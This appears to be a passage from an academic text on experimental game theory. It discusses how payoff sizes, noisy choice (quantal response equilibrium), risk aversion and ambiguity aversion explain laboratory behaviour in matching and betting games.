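Ochs set X at 1, 4 or 9, and 16 people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds. Row players chose U more often when X was higher. The mixed equilibrium doesn't predict this, because Row's probabilities depend only on Column's payoffs, so she plays U half the time whatever X is. A theory that uses only rankings can't explain it either, since X = 4 and X = 9 give the same ranking of all the cells.

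A similar effect occurs when people play only once. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) starts from a version in which Row gets 8 for either match and 4 otherwise. Raising Row's payoff in one matching cell to 32 led most row players to choose the row containing that cell, and lowering it to 4.4 led most to choose the other row. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) explains both results by assuming that players try to avoid regret.

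Goeree and colleagues explain Ochs's results with quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players in this model usually choose better strategies more often than worse ones, but they make mistakes. In the common logit version, Row plays U with probability

exp(π(U)/μ) / (exp(π(U)/μ) + exp(π(D)/μ)),

where π is the expected payoff and μ measures how error-prone she is. Column's probabilities follow the same rule. In equilibrium, each player's expected payoffs take the other's mistakes into account. As μ falls from very high values to zero, play moves from uniformly random choice to a Nash equilibrium, as *S Equilibrium* (2023) illustrates. A higher X makes U more attractive against any given mixture of L and R, so Row plays it more often.

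The logit model depends on payoff sizes even more than expected utility does. If U is better than D by 1 and μ is 1, Row chooses U 73% of the time. Multiplying all her payoffs by 10 raises this to over 99.99%, even though a positive affine change like this one doesn't affect her preferences over gambles. Multiplying μ by 10 as well would keep the prediction the same. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the prediction.

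McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber (2000) tested the effect of scale with groups of 12 people at Caltech. Their games have the same structure as Ochs's but different payoffs:

| Game | Row's payoffs at (U, L) and (D, R) | Column's payoff for a mismatch | Nash prediction for U and L | Average observed for U and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 10 | 10 | 50%, 10% | 64%, 23% |
| B | 90, 10 | 40 | 50%, 10% | 63%, 25% |
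| C | 360, 40 | 40 | 50%, 10% | 59%, 26% |
| D | 40, 10 | 10 | 50%, 20% | 55%, 33% |

Games A, B and C differ only in the overall size of each player's payoffs, and people played them similarly. This fits the cardinal reading but not a logit model with risk-neutral players and a fixed μ. Games A and D have the same ranking of outcomes for Row but different relative payoff sizes, and both players behaved differently in the two games. That comparison is less certain because only two groups played D, and their row players chose U 46% and 64% of the time.

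Goeree and colleagues then designed a game to separate mistakes from risk aversion. The payoffs are in cents:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| D | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

U and L are the safe strategies. If the players are risk-neutral, Row plays U and Column plays R with a probability of 53% each in the Nash equilibrium, and Column would still play R at least half the time if they made mistakes. If Column played R less than half the time, D would have the higher expected payoff, so Row would play U less than half the time. R would then be better than L for Column, so Column would play R more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

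Sixty-eight people played the game for ten rounds, in six sessions. They chose R only 35% of the time on average, and less than half the time in every session, so mistakes by risk-neutral players can't explain the results. Risk aversion alone doesn't explain them either. With square-root utility, U and R are each chosen 35% of the time in the Nash equilibrium, but people chose U 47% of the time.

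A logit model with utility x^(1−r), where r = 0 means risk neutrality, fits both frequencies. The fit alone is weak evidence, because the model has two adjustable parameters, r and μ, and only two frequencies to fit. The r estimates are stronger evidence because they are almost the same in all three sets of games: 0.42 in Ochs's, 0.43 in games A to D and 0.44 in the safe-and-risky game. Participants in the safe-and-risky game also chose between lotteries with the same payoffs, which gave an r estimate of 0.31. Ochs paid in lottery tickets, so his participants should have appeared risk-neutral if the procedure worked. The estimates of μ varied much more, from 0.010 to 0.150, perhaps partly because the experiments used different payoff scales.

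These results support a cardinal reading combined with noisy choice. All of these estimates of r are also above about 0.24, the level at which B becomes rationalizable in the betting game with prizes of $20 and $8.

### The betting game in the laboratory

*Uncertainty Aversion in Game Theory* (Calford 2017) reports an experiment with what is in effect the betting game. The column player chooses X or Y, and the row player can bet on X (strategy A), bet on Y (strategy B) or play safe (strategy C). A winning bet pays 25 Canadian dollars, a losing bet 14 and the safe strategy 18. If the row player bets, the column player gets 20 from X and 12 from Y. If the row player plays safe, the column player gets 12 from X and 22 from Y.

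For a risk-neutral row player, γ would be about 0.73, so only (A, X) is rationalizable. If the row player is risk-averse enough that u(25) + u(14) ≤ 2u(18), every strategy is rationalizable. The same is true if the row player is sufficiently averse to ambiguity, whatever the shape of u. Ambiguity aversion is therefore a separate reason to play safe that the payoff numbers don't include.

To measure risk aversion, Calford had participants choose between an even chance of $25 or $10, an even chance of $23 or $11, and $15 for certain. To measure ambiguity aversion, he had them choose between winning $30 for a red ball from an urn with five red and five yellow balls, and winning $30.10 for a red ball from an urn with an unknown mixture. Of 206 people, Calford excluded 21 who chose the middle gamble and 69 who made a mistake in the comprehension questions.

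In a second treatment, new participants played as the column player against someone from the first treatment. Some of them saw that person's answers to both tests before choosing.

| Row player's attitudes | Row players who chose A | Column players who chose X after seeing these attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk aversion, not ambiguity-averse | 74% | 100% |
| Low risk aversion, ambiguity-averse | 58% | 92% |
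| High risk aversion, not ambiguity-averse | 61% | 56% |
| High risk aversion, ambiguity-averse | 41% | 30% |

Among row players, each attitude seems to matter, but only the difference between 74% and 41% is statistically significant. The row players in the first group had only one rationalizable strategy, and about a quarter of them didn't choose it.

The column players' choices are clearer evidence for the cardinal reading. They all faced the same payoffs, and Calford assigned their opponents at random from a selected group. Yet those who learned that their opponent had taken the certain $15 were much less likely to choose X. They seem to have reasoned as Column does in the betting game, where his best choice depends on how cautious Row is. Learning that an opponent was ambiguity-averse made no significant difference when column players also saw the opponent's risk test result. It did make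 a significant difference when they saw only the ambiguity result, with 67% choosing X against an ambiguity-averse opponent and 96% against other opponents.

In the first treatment, people also played as the column player without learning anything about their opponent. Their choices showed no relation to their guesses about the opponent's attitudes. Calford concludes that they were very unsure of those attitudes, which makes it hard to defend the standard assumption that players know each other's utilities.

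Calford also found that 55% of risk-averse people were ambiguity-averse, compared with 25% of the others. Researchers who measure only risk aversion may therefore attribute some of the effect of ambiguity aversion to it. This could explain why Goeree and colleagues estimated a higher r from the game than from the lotteries.

### Best replies to stated beliefs

Experimenters can also ask people what they expect their opponents to do, and then check whether their choices are best replies to those expectations. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues did this at the University of Nottingham in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* (2019), using eight games with three strategies per player. In each game, 100 participants ranked the possible pairs of payoffs, estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each strategy, and then chose their own strategy with these answers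 still on the screen.

If we assume that people maximise their own expected money, 54% of the choices were best replies, compared with 33% for random choice. The average was still 54% when Alempaki and colleagues replaced each amount x with x^0.8 or x^0.5, but the share changed in some games. The square root raised it from 42% to 54% in one game and lowered it in others. This is a limited test of risk aversion because it gives everyone the same utility function.

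Forty-four of the participants ranked payoff pairs as if they disliked inequality, so money payoffs don't match even the order of their preferences. When Alempaki and colleagues used every participant's own rankings instead of money, the share of best replies rose from 54% to 57%. But this comparison isn't an ordinal test, because they averaged the ranks as if they were equally spaced utilities.

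In this study, people were less likely to depart from their best reply when doing so would lower their payoff more, so the sizes of the payoffs mattered, as they do in quantal response equilibrium. People also tended to avoid a best reply if it could lead to the lowest payoff in the game, which can be identified from a ranking of the payoffs alone. The study mainly shows that choice is noisy, and it gives little reason to prefer one utility function to another.

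### Larger datasets and higher stakes

Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-by-two games. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, compare these data with choices that Moore and colleagues collected in 144 games whose payoffs were the ranks 1 to 4. In both datasets, people played the equilibrium strategy most often when both players had a dominant strategy, and less often as the games required more reasoning.

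A classification based on rankings thus predicts much about how people play, but payoff sizes may still matter. People can treat the ranks 1 to 4 as amounts, and the comparison averages over many games. Experiments with two-by-two games also can't test mixed dominance, which differs from pure dominance only when a player has at least three strategies.

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number is another way to change their size without changing their order. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, higher stakes usually had modest effects on people. For example, contributions to a shared fund change little, and people offered a share of a sum of money reject fewer offers when the stakes are very high. But risk aversion increases with the stakes, as Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 when they multiplied lottery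 payoffs by 20, 50 and 90. Multiplying sums of money is therefore not always equivalent to a positive affine change of utilities. In a game like the betting game, it could make a previously dominated safe strategy rationalizable.
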